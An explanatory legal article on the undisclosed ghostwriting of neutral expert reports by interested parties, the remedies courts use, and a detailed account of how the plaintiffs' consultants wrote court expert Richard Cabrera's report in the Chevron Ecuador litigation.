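# Undisclosed Drafting of Neutral Expert Reports by Interested Parties, and the Remedies for It

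## What a neutral report is and why its authorship matters

A neutral expert is a specialist appointed by a court, tribunal or agency, or under a contract, to serve the decision-maker rather than one side. The expert studies a technical question, such as why a building leaks or how badly an accident hurt someone, and signs a report. Judges, officials and the public give the report extra weight because its author has no stake in the answer. That reason no longer holds when an interested party, meaning a person or company that gains or loses by the report's conclusions, writes a substantial part of the text and nobody tells the people who will rely on it. This is usually called ghostwriting or undisclosed drafting. It occurs in lawsuits, injury compensation, regulation and commercial auditing, and the same question now arises for outside evaluations of AI models, where the developer may help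 write the text.

Suppose a court appoints an engineer in a dispute over a leaking roof. The building owner's consultant emails him forty pages on the cause of the leak and the cost of repair. The engineer changes a few headings, signs the document and files it, and the builder's lawyers read it as his own work. Something similar happened in the pollution case against Chevron in Ecuador, where the plaintiffs' consultants wrote most of the report that the court's expert, Richard Cabrera, filed as his own.

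Many cases are less clear. In an appeal to the Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest civil court, the appellant complained that a court expert had not seen the alleged roof damage himself. He had used photographs from a private report that one side's expert had prepared months earlier without the other side present. The court of appeal had refused to annul the court expert's report because it thought borrowing from another expert's work was not sufficient grounds on its own. The appellant replied that the borrowed part concerned the nature, extent, seriousness and origin of the damage, which was most of what the court expert had to decide.

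### Neutral experts and party experts

US federal judges appoint neutral experts under *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge may appoint someone the parties agree on or choose someone independently. The expert must tell the parties about any findings, and any party may question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition, and cross-examine them in court.

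The English equivalent is the single joint expert, who prepares a report for the court on behalf of two or more parties under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the civil procedure rules on expert evidence. Each party may send the expert instructions but must copy them to the others at the same time. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), the expert owes an equal duty to all the parties and should not meet one side alone unless everyone has agreed in writing or the court has directed it.

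Arbitration tribunals, the private panels that decide many commercial disputes, can also appoint experts. Nessi (2016), in *Expert Witness*, compared the main arbitration rules and found them strict about these experts' neutrality. The rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, for example, require the expert to sign a declaration of impartiality and independence, and all parties get a copy.

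Court-appointed experts are the norm in civil-law countries such as Germany, Switzerland and France, where the judge actively investigates the facts. German and Swiss lawyers usually regard the expert as an auxiliary of the court, according to Nessi, and a party can challenge the expert for bias much as it could a judge.

A party expert is someone whom one side chooses and pays. The expert usually still owes the court a duty of honesty or independence, which in England overrides any obligation to the client. Readers still give the evidence less weight. Nessi quotes the law professor John Langbein, who wrote in 1985 that American expert witnesses were known as "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. This distrust has some basis. In an experiment described in UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* (2013), forensic experts who believed they were working for prosecutors tended to rate sex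 offenders as more likely to reoffend than experts who believed they were working for the defence.

In some countries the difference is a matter of law as well as trust. Under German and Swiss law as of 2016, a party expert's report carried no more evidential weight than the party's own allegations. French law is slightly less strict. *La force probante du rapport d'expertise dans le cadre d'une procédure judiciaire* (2020) quotes a Cour de cassation ruling that a court may not base its decision solely on a report from an expert chosen by one party, even if the other party was invited to attend. A 2023 commentary on the legal site bjda.fr interprets the case law as allowing two such reports from the same side to suffice, though its author still considers a court-ordered report much safer.

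A document's legal effect can therefore depend on who is named as its author. A French court could not base a judgment solely on a report from the owner's consultant, but it could if the court expert had signed the same text.

Different tests govern who may draft a party expert's report. The US rule calls for a report "prepared and signed by the witness" (Law Journal Newsletters, 2010), but courts mostly look at whose opinions and analysis the report contains, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Expert Reports Ghostwritten by Counsel*.

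### Degrees of involvement

No neutral expert can work without the parties, who may own the building, hold the medical records or know how the machine works. Some involvement is normal, so it helps to distinguish degrees of involvement. Much of the evidence on actual practice comes from *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), which draws on interviews with US federal judges conducted for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts.

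1. Supplying data. The party hands over samples, records or access. In one case from the Federal Judicial Center interviews, the expert needed a list of secret ingredients, and the judge and the parties worked out a way for the defendant's agent to pass on the secrets and discuss nothing else.
2. Correcting facts. The party reads a draft and points out a wrong date or a misread figure. This is fair only if both sides get the draft. A French court of appeal annulled an expert's report in January 2014 because one party had never received the preliminary version and so could not comment on it, as a case digest on justice.fr (2018) records.
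3. Editing wording. English guidance allows people to ask an expert for changes that improve accuracy, clarity, internal consistency, completeness or relevance. It forbids requests that would distort the expert's true opinion, and the expert should refuse any suggestion that does not match their own view.
4. Drafting findings. The party writes the passages on what the evidence shows. The expert may still draw the conclusions, but draws them from somebody else's account of the facts.
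5. Writing the conclusions. Only the signature is the expert's own. In England this collides with the statement every expert must sign, that the opinions are "my true and complete professional opinions".

Disclosure matters at every step, including the first, as the borrowed roof photographs show. A report stays neutral if a party openly supplies data or corrects a date. But if the party writes the findings and conclusions, disclosure keeps readers from being deceived without making the report neutral. It is still a party's document with a neutral person's endorsement, and readers should probably treat it as one.

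Secret drafting nearly always requires ex parte contact, in which one side communicates with a judge or neutral expert without the other's knowledge. Willging's earlier study, also titled *Court-Appointed Experts* (1986), argued that courts should prohibit parties from having such contact with the court's expert. Rule 706 does not expressly ban it. About half of the judges who answered a question about it in the Federal Judicial Center interviews had let the expert communicate separately with one or more parties. Often there was a good reason, the clearest being a private medical examination. In several cases, though, the researchers thought the contact was more for convenience than necessity.

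### Three harms of concealment

Concealing who wrote a ghostwritten report does damage even if every sentence in it is true, first because readers give it the weight due to a neutral report. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome on the disputed issue had matched the advice of the court's expert. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said it had and two said it had not. In the other five cases, the expert had offered no advice or the judge had combined it with other information. In one large group of claims over working conditions, the juries followed the court's physician in every individual case, sometimes for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant.

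Those figures overstate the effect somewhat. Judges tend to appoint an expert when the parties' own evidence is missing or deadlocked, so the expert's opinion was always likely to be decisive. And 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor in the outcome, or not the most important one.

Laboratory evidence is less clear. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed a re-enacted rape trial to 686 registered voters. The mock jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than a party's expert. But *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* summarises earlier research in which mock jurors thought an expert more credible, and voted more often for the side that hired the expert, when the expert did not know which side was asking. This suggests that apparent impartiality does make an expert more persuasive.

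Brekke and colleagues also found that jurors who deliberated responded less to the content of the court expert's testimony than to the content of a party expert's. These jurors were watching a video, so it is very uncertain whether the result carries over to written reports. If it does, readers would be less likely to notice a slant in a neutral expert's report than in a party expert's, including a slant introduced by a ghostwriter.

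On balance, the judges' answers seem the better guide, because judges and officials are the main readers of these reports. Their answers are consistent with a 2018 French article on bjda.fr, which remarks that judges often defer to the court's expert, either for convenience or because technical matters overwhelm them. Tennessee even forbids anyone to tell a jury that the court appointed the expert, and the commentary from Tennessee Courts explains that this information could have undue impact.

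Undisclosed drafting also harms the opposing party, which does not know whom to question. The usual ways of questioning a report are directed at the person who signed it. In England, a single joint expert does not normally give oral evidence. Each party may put one set of written questions, within 28 days and only for clarification, unless the court or the other party allows more. American lawyers have stronger tools in deposition and cross-examination, but use them lightly. They deposed the court's expert in only about one case in four, and although most of the judges whose experts testified mentioned some cross-examination, none suggested that it had unsettled the expert.

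If a consultant wrote the text, even a good cross-examination questions the wrong person. The engineer can't explain why the draft leaves out a second cause of the leak, because he didn't make that choice, and the opponent has no reason to ask for the consultant's contract, fee or earlier drafts. In *Neutral Science Panels*, a US study of two panels of court-appointed scientists in the silicone breast implant litigation, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) recommended that courts check for conflicts of interest even among the colleagues who directly assist a panel member.

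An interested drafter can also slant a report without writing anything false, by choosing favourable samples or leaving out an unfavourable study or a rival explanation. Experts in English courts must consider all material facts and, where the facts are disputed, give a separate opinion on each version, but a reader can't tell from the finished report whether anyone has done so.

Selective use of evidence is less dangerous in a party expert's report, because everyone expects it and the opposing expert has every reason to fill the gaps. A neutral expert often has no opposing expert. A party in England may hire an adviser to check the single joint expert's work, but it can't recover the cost from the other side. Omissions are hardest to see when one or both parties fail to offer credible expert evidence. In the US, half of the 36 judges who had used Rule 706 only once told Cecil and Willging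 that this had happened.

An expert who carefully checks a draft written by someone else reduces the risk of false statements, but does much less to correct for evidence the drafter never showed them. This weakens the objection that an expert who reads, checks and agrees with every line has done nothing wrong. An expert who did check carefully also loses little by disclosing who wrote the draft.

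### Remedies

The responses available to a court or other decision-maker are these:

- Disclosure and questioning: the authorship comes into the open, and the other side may question the people involved.
- Reduced weight: the report stays in evidence, but the decision-maker trusts it less.
- Exclusion, or suppression: a ruling that nobody may use the report as evidence.
- Replacement: a new expert does the work again.
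- Setting aside: a court cancels a decision because of how the decision-maker reached it.
- Sanctions on persons: costs orders, loss of fees, professional discipline, fines or prison.

Most of these remedies predate any particular scandal about ghostwriting. An older official answer in the records of the French Assemblée nationale mentions calling the expert in for clarification, annulling the report, ordering a new one and striking the expert off the official list for serious misconduct. In England, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales, breaking the rules on experts can lead to costs penalties, a smaller fee or an inadmissible report. In extreme cases where someone has misled the court, it can lead to a fine or imprisonment for contempt. Mosby's *A fundamentally flawed report* describes a replacement by consent, in which all the parties agreed that nobody could rely on a court-appointed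 expert's report and that a new psychologist was necessary.

### Four questions for every case

The remedy that fits depends on facts that people often run together, so it is worth asking four things separately.

Who wrote it? The answer should go passage by passage, since one report can mix the expert's own measurements with a party's conclusions.

The expert nearly always knew about the interested party's drafting. It matters a great deal whether the judge and the opposing side also knew, because an opponent who knew and said nothing has a much weaker complaint.

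Whether the undisclosed drafting mattered depends on reliance and materiality. Reliance is the use the decision-maker actually made of the report, whatever the decision-maker says about it. Materiality is whether the tainted report, or the tainted part of it, could have changed the decision. A judge can rely on a report whose tainted part made no difference, and can also disclaim a report that shaped the whole case.

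When undisclosed drafting is discovered, courts sometimes throw out the report, the judgment or both. Sometimes they penalise the people involved but let the decision stand, and sometimes nothing happens.

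## How the plaintiffs' consultants wrote the court expert's report in the Chevron case in Ecuador

The making of the Cabrera report is unusually well documented because the people responsible kept a diary, emailed each other often and let a film crew into their meetings.

In 2003 residents of the Oriente, Ecuador's eastern rainforest region, sued Chevron in the town of Lago Agrio on behalf of about 30,000 people. They wanted compensation for pollution from oil fields that a Texaco subsidiary had operated until the early 1990s, when the state company PetroEcuador took over. Chevron had bought Texaco in 2001. Steven Donziger, a New York lawyer, led the plaintiffs' team. His closest Ecuadorian colleagues were the lawyer Pablo Fajardo and the campaigner Luis Yanza.

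The plaintiffs won in February 2011, and Chevron sued Donziger and others in New York for fraud the same month. Judge Lewis Kaplan set out the facts in *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2014) after a seven-week trial without a jury, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his judgment in *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2016). Both courts looked only at how the plaintiffs had won and did not decide whether Texaco had polluted the area.

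### Getting a friendly expert appointed

The Lago Agrio court originally planned to inspect the oil sites one by one. Each side nominated experts to take samples, and neutral "settling experts" would resolve their disagreements. In February 2006 the settling experts filed their first report, on the Sacha-53 site, and concluded that Texaco had fully cleaned it up. Donziger called the report "disastrous" in his notebook. He had expected the result and had secretly paid two Ecuadorian engineers, Gustavo Pinto and Fernando Reyes, to offer themselves to the court as independent monitors and criticise the settling experts, but the judge never appointed the engineers.

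The plaintiffs now wanted to drop the inspections and have a single "global" expert assess all the damage. Donziger disliked this idea at first, writing in May 2006 that the team would have no control over someone the judge appointed.

Kaplan found that the judge, Germán Yánez, changed his mind because the plaintiffs' team had leverage over him. Yánez was facing a sexual harassment complaint, and people at the court wrongly suspected that the plaintiffs were behind it. Donziger's team drafted its own misconduct complaint and let Yánez know they might file it. He then cancelled nearly all the remaining inspections. The evidence is strong because it comes from Donziger's notebook and his email to Joseph Kohn, the Philadelphia lawyer who was paying for much of the case.

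Donziger wanted a global expert who would "totally play ball with us" while appearing to work for the court. Reyes was his first choice, but Judge Yánez felt bound by an earlier agreement to pick someone the court had already appointed. The team turned to Richard Cabrera, one of the settling experts. They interviewed him and urged Yánez in private meetings to appoint him, which Yánez did on 19 March 2007.

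Kaplan also found that Donziger had implicitly promised Cabrera lifetime work on the clean-up. This finding is weaker than the others. Donziger had made that offer to Reyes, and Kaplan inferred the offer to Cabrera because Donziger's notes of the two conversations were so similar.

### Planning and paying for the report

On 3 March 2007, sixteen days before Cabrera's appointment, Donziger's team met to plan the global expert's report. Cabrera attended, as did the crew of *Crude*, a documentary about the case that Donziger had recruited Joe Berlinger to make. Fajardo told the meeting that "the work isn't going to be the expert's" and that everyone would contribute to the report, which Cabrera would review and sign. Ann Maest, a scientist who worked for the plaintiffs and for Stratus Consulting, an environmental firm in Boulder, Colorado, remarked that Chevron would not be contributing, and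 people laughed.

Donziger had lunch with some of his American experts the next day, again on camera. Maest pointed out that the existing reports showed contamination only at the oil pits and stations. Donziger answered that the team could extrapolate to a radius of 300 metres based on its theory alone, and get money for it. This shows that he expected the plaintiffs' team to make that decision. It does not prove that the final report contained such an extrapolation, because he was describing what they would do if funds ran out. When another expert called Cabrera's presence the day before "totally bizarre", Donziger told the film crew that this was off the record.

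Later that month Fajardo sent Donziger a work plan. Fajardo had assigned most of the tasks to the plaintiffs' own people and consultants, and few to Cabrera. The plaintiffs' lawyers were to review the first draft. The last item, submission to the court, was followed by the words "Everyone silent".

Yánez soon alarmed the team by considering appointing a second global expert for Chevron's side. Fajardo's warning email called the judge the cook, Cabrera the waiter and Chevron the other restaurant. Donziger later testified that they used code names so that anyone else reading the messages would not know whom they meant. Yánez dropped the idea, and on 13 June Cabrera swore to act with complete impartiality and independence from the parties.

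By then Cabrera had taken money from the plaintiffs. Some of the payments were open, because the plaintiffs had asked for the global expert and the court had therefore approved his fees and ordered them to pay. But Yanza had also told Donziger in April that they had given Cabrera "some money in advance", and the team later paid him from an account they called the secret account in their emails. Kohn wired about $120,000 into this account in three transfers between August 2007 and February 2008. Two days after the first transfer, $33,000 went to Cabrera. Donziger had led Kohn to believe that the court was paying the expert.

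The defendants said the extra money was an advance on expenses, to keep the work going while the court was paralysed. Kaplan found no persuasive evidence of such delays. Ecuadorian law also barred experts from taking anything of value from the parties, because the judge had to set their fees beforehand. The team gave Cabrera other help, including life insurance and a secretary who was the girlfriend of one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

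Cabrera began sampling in July 2007. Donziger later conceded that he could not recall Cabrera sampling any site that the plaintiffs had not recommended. In an email that July, Donziger proposed cutting the number of samples and added that "we'll change the focus of the data at our offices". Chevron's lawyers noticed how familiar Cabrera seemed with the plaintiffs' team and repeatedly complained to the court, which only reminded Cabrera of his role. Cabrera told the judge that it was an insult to link him with the plaintiffs' lawyers.

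### Who wrote what

Stratus, the plaintiffs' consulting firm, signed a contract for the work in August 2007. The most detailed account of the drafting is *Declaración de Douglas Beltman en calidad de testigo* (Beltman, 2013), the sworn statement of the Stratus executive who ran the project. Beltman wrote the first draft of substantial parts of the main text in English. He wrote in the first person as though he were Cabrera, the court's expert, and named Cabrera as the author in the opening sentence.

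He emailed his draft to Donziger on 27 February 2008. On 12 March he sent a version for translation into Spanish, with gaps for the unfinished annexes, and on 30 March he was still commenting on the table of damages. On the morning of 1 April Donziger emailed him the final version to translate back into English. Later that day Cabrera went to the Lago Agrio court with the plaintiffs, their supporters and some journalists, and filed the report as his own. It put the damages at $16.3 billion.

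Stratus and its subcontractors also drafted 11 of the report's annexes, which numbered 24 by Beltman's count and 21 by Kaplan's. Donziger and Fajardo told Beltman whose names to put on them, and he tracked the names in a table. According to Beltman, Donziger wanted to make it harder for anyone to find out that Stratus had written the annexes. The annex on drinking water came from a consultancy the plaintiffs had hired, and one of its employees appeared in the report as a member of Cabrera's independent technical team.

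Kaplan saw no evidence that Cabrera had ever reviewed the report he signed. Beltman never discussed its substance with him and thought Cabrera lacked the skills to carry out or review such an assessment alone. Every damages figure in Stratus's drafts reappeared unchanged in the filed report. But Cabrera did not testify in New York, so his own account is missing.

Donziger had also set some of the assumptions behind those figures. Letters Blogatory's *Lago Agrio*, a blog post by a legal commentator, lists several from Beltman's statement. Stratus was to assign no responsibility to PetroEcuador and ignore the clean-up already under way. It was also to apply a soil standard of 100 parts per million, which it knew would raise the estimated cost. Stratus had cost estimates from a Houston firm but did not use them for the report because Donziger wanted different ones.

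### Staging a disagreement

The day after the filing, Fajardo emailed the team to tell reporters that the report was good but incomplete, and to stick to one line: "PLEASE, WE ARE NOT HAPPY". Stratus then helped write the plaintiffs' formal objections to its own work. The plaintiffs filed them on 16 September 2008, one day after Chevron asked the court to strike out the report, and complained that Cabrera's omissions broadly favoured Chevron.

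In October Cabrera wrote to the court that neither side was fully satisfied with his report, and that this was "clear evidence of my impartiality". In November he accepted some of the plaintiffs' criticisms and added $11 billion to the damages. Stratus and the plaintiffs' team had written that answer as well. Kaplan's findings on these documents come down to the following:

| Document | Date | Name on it | Who wrote it |
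|---|---|---|---|
| Work plan for the court | June 2007 | Cabrera | The plaintiffs' team |
| Main report and annexes | April 2008 | Cabrera and his technical team | Mostly Stratus, with others working for the plaintiffs |
| Objections to the report | September 2008 | The plaintiffs | Stratus and the plaintiffs' team |
| Supplementary report answering the objections | November 2008 | Cabrera | Stratus and the plaintiffs' team |

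The plaintiffs' side wrote the court expert's report and then pretended to complain about it. Complaints from both sides, which people often treat as a sign that a neutral expert is doing the job properly, were therefore no evidence of that here.

Donziger kept the secret from his own side too. Beltman was not to tell the plaintiffs' spokeswoman, Karen Hinton. When she asked for a health report that Stratus had turned into one of Cabrera's annexes, he told her he wasn't sure of its history, so she would not hand it out under its real author's name. He also asked scientists and academics to endorse the Cabrera report without telling them that Stratus had drafted it.

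The deception reached American courts before the report was written. In September 2007 Donziger asked another consultant, Mark Quarles, to declare in a related New York case that Cabrera had never met the plaintiffs or taken suggestions from them about his work plan. Quarles signed a weaker statement, and later testified that he would not have signed even that if he had known the truth.

### How it came out

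Chevron's first evidence of the collaboration came from the documentary *Crude*, which opened at a film festival in January 2009. It included a scene in which Carlos Beristain, a member of Cabrera's supposedly neutral staff, worked directly with the plaintiffs and their lawyers. Donziger and Fajardo had already asked for cuts. After the screening, Fajardo begged again, writing that the images were "so serious that we could lose everything". Berlinger removed them from the DVD, but they stayed in the version on Netflix, and someone at Chevron noticed them there.

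In December 2009, Chevron asked the federal court in Denver for documents under Section 1782, a US statute that lets a party to a foreign case obtain evidence from people in the United States. Chevron pointed out that parts of the Cabrera report resembled publications by Stratus employees and documents that Stratus had produced in a mediation. The court granted the request on 4 March 2010.

Donziger had hired new lawyers to fight this, including Jeffrey Shinder of New York, and assured them that Cabrera was independent. According to *Ecuador plaintiffs suffer setback in Chevron case* (Parloff, 2013), Shinder later testified that he interviewed Beltman in Boulder on 17 March, with Donziger in the room. About an hour and 45 minutes in, he said, Beltman admitted having written significant portions of the report. Shinder resigned from the case the next day.

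At the end of March one of the Ecuadorian lawyers, Julio Prieto, wrote to Donziger that releasing the Stratus emails could destroy the case and that "all of us, your attorneys, might go to jail". The team tried to delay the release. Fajardo signed a declaration for the Denver court that said the plaintiffs had given Cabrera documents but did not mention the ghostwriting or the secret payments. One of the plaintiffs' American lawyers had read a draft and asked why it left out the most important part. The team eventually filed the declaration in fifteen American proceedings.

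The Denver court ordered Stratus to hand over its files anyway. In June 2010 Fajardo told the Lago Agrio court that the plaintiffs had given Cabrera proposed findings and valuations, but still did not admit that they had written the report. The plaintiffs' team also commissioned new expert reports to "cleanse" Cabrera's.

Meanwhile Chevron had brought a Section 1782 case against Berlinger, who had to produce more than 600 hours of unused footage, some of it showing the planning meeting of 3 March 2007. Chevron also obtained a large collection of Donziger's documents and emails through a case against him.

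Chevron had suspected Cabrera since 2007 but could prove very little until it obtained evidence in the United States. Donziger had assumed that Chevron would never obtain evidence in Ecuador, and he was largely right, since the defendants refused to produce documents from there. The secret came out because American courts could reach the consultants, the film-makers and Donziger.

### The Stratus declarations

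Stratus, Beltman and Maest were defendants in Chevron's fraud suit until they settled in the spring of 2013. Parloff (2013) reported in *Experts for Ecuadorian plaintiffs suing Chevron disavow all their scientific findings* that Chevron dropped its claims against them and they agreed to testify truthfully. In their declarations, Beltman and Maest both swore that Donziger had directed Stratus to ghostwrite the Cabrera report, and they disavowed essentially all their scientific conclusions in the case. Beltman also stated that he knew of no scientific data showing that petroleum contamination in the Oriente had harmed anyone's health.

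Chevron's general counsel said he was pleased that Stratus had come forward "to reveal the truth". Craig Smyser, who represented the Ecuadorian plaintiffs in New York, said that Chevron had bullied Stratus until it faced financial extinction. He added in CSRwire's *In Chevron Case, Stratus' Truth-Telling Loses Out to Oil Company Money* that Chevron got testimony by paying for it or by intimidating people.

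The witnesses had just escaped a ruinous lawsuit, so their declarations deserve some suspicion, but on who wrote the report they only add detail to other evidence. Beltman had told Shinder the same thing three years earlier, while still working for the plaintiffs, and Donziger admitted at trial that Stratus had written most of the report.

The scientific retraction is much harder to trust, because only three months earlier a lawyer for Stratus had told the court that the firm found contamination at every well site and station sampled.

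### The defence

Donziger denied the ghostwriting until about the end of 2010, then argued that Ecuadorian law and practice allowed it. He had set out the fullest version of this argument in an unsent letter to fellow lawyers, drafted in spring 2010. He wrote that the experts who inspected the individual sites, including Chevron's, had worked closely with the parties for years with the court's knowledge. The plaintiffs had requested the global report and were paying for it, the court had told the parties to give Cabrera materials, and Chevron had boycotted the process. On this view, Cabrera was closer to a party expert than to a neutral one. But in the same letter Donziger also described what he called the traditional Ecuadorian view, that so much collaboration with a court-appointed expert was improper.

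Kaplan rejected the defence entirely. Everyone knew that the inspection experts worked with the side that had nominated them and could allow for it, but Cabrera had sworn to be independent, and the Lago Agrio court had repeatedly instructed him to be impartial. If the arrangement was normal, it is hard to see why the team used code names and a secret account, or why Cabrera kept denying any connection with the plaintiffs.

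Charles Calmbacher, an industrial hygienist whom the plaintiffs had nominated for the first inspections, told Donziger in a 2004 email that it was "highly unusual" for a court expert to let others contribute to the writing. Calmbacher was not an authority on Ecuadorian law, but Donziger had at least heard the objection from someone on his own side.

Even if Ecuadorian custom excused working with Cabrera, it would not excuse lying to the court about it. It is still reasonable to be uneasy about an American judge deciding what is normal in an Ecuadorian court. Under cross-examination, Shinder admitted that he had never researched whether Ecuadorian law permitted the arrangement, and that Donziger had not tried to stop him from interviewing Beltman. Fajardo and Yanza, who could have explained local practice, did not testify.

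At trial Donziger's lawyer, Richard Friedman, conceded that some ghostwriting had occurred and that Donziger had tried hard to hide it. He argued that this made no difference, because the Ecuadorian judge claimed to have disregarded the report.

On appeal, Donziger and the two Ecuadorian plaintiffs who appealed with him did not challenge the sufficiency of the evidence for Kaplan's findings. They argued instead that Chevron had no standing to sue, that American courts should respect the Ecuadorian judgment, and that Kaplan lacked the power to grant the relief. The Ecuadorians also disputed his jurisdiction over them. The Second Circuit therefore treated the facts as undisputed and did not re-examine them. Leaving the evidence unchallenged is not quite an admission, since American appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact and lawyers often focus on questions of law. But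 no higher American court has found Kaplan's account of the report wrong.

A group of international law professors filed a brief supporting Donziger's side in the appeal, as did Amnesty International and several environmental organisations. Another group of international law scholars joined the Business Roundtable, an association of company chief executives, in a brief for Chevron. In a heading, the *Donziger Post Trial Brief* (2013) calls the New York lawsuit a "collateral, preemptive attack" on the enforcement of the Ecuadorian judgment. This is a serious complaint about Chevron's tactics, but it doesn't change who wrote the Cabrera report.

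### The pollution itself

None of this settles what Texaco did in the Oriente. Kaplan assumed that the area was polluted, accepted that Texaco might bear some responsibility, and expressed no opinion on whether the plaintiffs had a just cause. Donziger's lawyers maintained that hundreds of inspections and expert reports, including some by Chevron's own experts, confirmed that the company had broken the law. Evidence in Chevron's favor includes the settling experts' conclusion about Sacha-53 and Beltman's observation that some of the most heavily contaminated soil samples came from places where PetroEcuador had operated.

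When Shinder resigned, he told Donziger that the ghostwriting had "irretrievably wounded" whatever environmental case there was. He later testified that it still bothered him that "we'll never know if there was a case to be made against Chevron".

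## Whether the Ecuadorian judgment relied on the report, and what remedies followed

The defence that the ghostwriting made no difference depends on whether the Lago Agrio court ignored the Cabrera report. The court's statements suggest that it ignored the report, but the figures in its judgment are very hard to explain unless somebody used it.

Judge Nicolás Zambrano signed the judgment on 14 February 2011. He ordered Chevron to pay $8.646 billion, and the same amount again in punitive damages unless it apologised publicly within 15 days. Chevron had asked the court to disregard Cabrera's report, and according to the judgment the court did not take it "into account". When Chevron asked for clarification, the court replied on 4 March that the report had "NO bearing on the decision", and that even if there had been fraud, it therefore could not have harmed the company.

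Kaplan (2014), in *Chevron Corporation v. Donziger et al*, examined this disclaimer in an appendix to his opinion. He ruled it inadmissible as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. He added that even if it were admissible, it would be only some evidence that the court had not relied on the report. That seems right, since a court that suspects a report is fraudulent has a reason to deny using it.

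Chevron claimed that the judgment drew on Cabrera's report directly for the number of waste pits, the cost of drinking water and the list of damage categories, and indirectly through later experts who had used the report. Kaplan accepted the claims about pits and water, accepted the claim about later experts in part, and rejected the claim about damage categories.

### The 880 pits

The largest item in the judgment was $5.396 billion for cleaning the soil around waste pits. The court assumed that each pit measured 60 by 40 metres and was 2.4 metres deep, and it added 5 metres on every side for leaks and spills. This gives 70 × 50 × 2.4, or 8,400 cubic metres of soil per pit. Multiplying by 880 pits gives 7,392,000 cubic metres, the total in the judgment. The award was therefore about $730 per cubic metre.

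The award was therefore proportional to the number of pits, at about $6.1 million per pit. As Kaplan pointed out, a count 10% too high would have increased the judgment by about $540 million.

The court gave three sources for the figure of 880: aerial photographs certified by Ecuador's Military Geographic Institute, documents from PetroEcuador, and the work of the expert Gerardo Barros. When Chevron asked for page numbers, the court mentioned only the photographs in its reply.

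An annex to Cabrera's report lists 916 pits. Spencer Lynch, a digital forensics expert who testified for Chevron, excluded the 36 that PetroEcuador had operated or that were marked as having no environmental impact, which left 880. Anyone preparing a judgment against Texaco's successor would naturally leave out those 36 pits, and could have done so by sorting one column of a spreadsheet.

Chevron's other witness on this point, James Ebert, specialised in interpreting aerial photographs. He testified that the photographs in the court file were black and white and so blurred that even an experienced analyst would have struggled to identify pits. Sharper copies showed that some of Cabrera's pits were really trees or above-ground tanks, so the match could not be explained by two people correctly counting 880 pits. Two people working separately from such poor pictures would have made different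 mistakes and were unlikely to have reached the same total. Kaplan concluded that the number could only have come from Cabrera's report.

He also noticed a gap in this argument that the defendants had never pointed out. No witness had searched the entire court record and confirmed that the figure of 880 appeared nowhere else. Chevron clearly could have arranged such a search, because its experts had made the record's 236,000 pages searchable for another purpose.

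Kaplan relied on two inferences instead. First, the defendants had not identified any other source, apart from the claim that Zambrano had counted the pits himself. Second, although the plaintiffs' lawyers badly wanted the court to have something other than Cabrera to cite, they cited only Cabrera when they claimed 916 pits in one of their last written arguments. They would presumably have used a better source if one had existed, which makes this a strong argument, though one from silence.

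Three arbitrators later examined the same question in Chevron's investment treaty case against Ecuador. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Second Partial Award on Track II* (2018), they found that none of the three sources named in the judgment listed 880 pits. Ecuador's experts argued that 880 was reasonable, since they had estimated about a thousand pits in the whole area by assuming three at each well and five at each production station. A Chevron expert replied that in 2007 PetroEcuador had put the number of pits still needing cleanup at only 370. The arbitrators set both arguments aside because they were asking where the number 880 came from, not whether it was plausible. They agreed with Kaplan that it came from Cabrera.

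They also concluded that Cabrera's report provided no scientific basis for the number. Two other Chevron experts had compared his annexes and found that one listed 118 pits at 39 sites, while another, based on the same photographs, listed only 62 at those sites.

Lynch was a little more cautious about the source. He thought the figure more likely than not came from either the annex filed in court or the Excel file behind it, which Stratus had prepared for the plaintiffs. Neither possibility helps the defence, but if somebody used the Excel file, the judgment relied on a private document from the plaintiffs' side, which would suggest a larger problem than a judge trusting the wrong expert.

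### Drinking water

The court awarded $150 million for drinking water. Cabrera had recommended $428 million. Barros rounded this to $430 million in his own report and called it grossly exaggerated, and the court agreed that $430 million was too high. The court found that 35% of the relevant population lacked drinkable water. Kaplan inferred that it had taken 35% of $430 million, which is $150.5 million, and rounded down. The judgment cites no other evidence for the amount.

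The court was openly sceptical of Cabrera's figure here and reduced it to 35% of the original amount, but it still relied on the report because it had no other figure to start from. A tainted estimate still sets the starting point when a judge discounts it, even though the judge may feel that the discount has solved the problem.

### Why the "cleansing" reports did not help

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the plaintiffs' team wanted its "cleansing" experts to repackage Cabrera's report and offer other grounds for the damages. With the Lago Agrio court's permission, the team filed seven new reports on 16 September 2010.

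A replacement report can solve the problem if its author starts again. The court could have decided the case on the new experts' evidence if they had taken their own samples, counted the pits and calculated the costs without using Cabrera's answers. But nobody had told them that Stratus wrote the Cabrera report. They deferred to it, and some relied on it directly. Any error they took from it then reappeared under a second expert's name, and a reader might have thought two independent experts agreed.

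Only one of the seven made a difference that Chevron could prove. The court awarded $200 million to restore plants and animals, and the only source it cited was a report by Lawrence Barnthouse. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court acknowledged that Barnthouse had reviewed Cabrera's report and prepared no damage report of his own. It even concluded that the plaintiffs had committed fraud by using his work, which is hard to reconcile with basing the award on it.

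Kaplan found that Chevron had not proved a link between Cabrera's report and the judgment through a report by Douglas Allen. Allen's report looked more important because the Ecuadorian court cited it for both the $5.4 billion soil award and the $600 million groundwater award. Allen admitted under questioning that he had relied on parts of Cabrera's report without checking the data. But he did not say he had relied on it for his estimates of soil and groundwater costs, and the court described his groundwater figure as a mere reference point that it did not accept.

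### The damage categories

Chevron also argued that the judgment copied its eight categories of damages from Cabrera's report. Kaplan found only seven in the report, which omitted soil restoration. Chevron cited a 2007 filing by Cabrera for the eighth, but that was a separate document in Spanish, and Chevron had not supplied a translation. The plaintiffs' final written argument listed eight categories, so the Ecuadorian court could just as easily have taken them from there.

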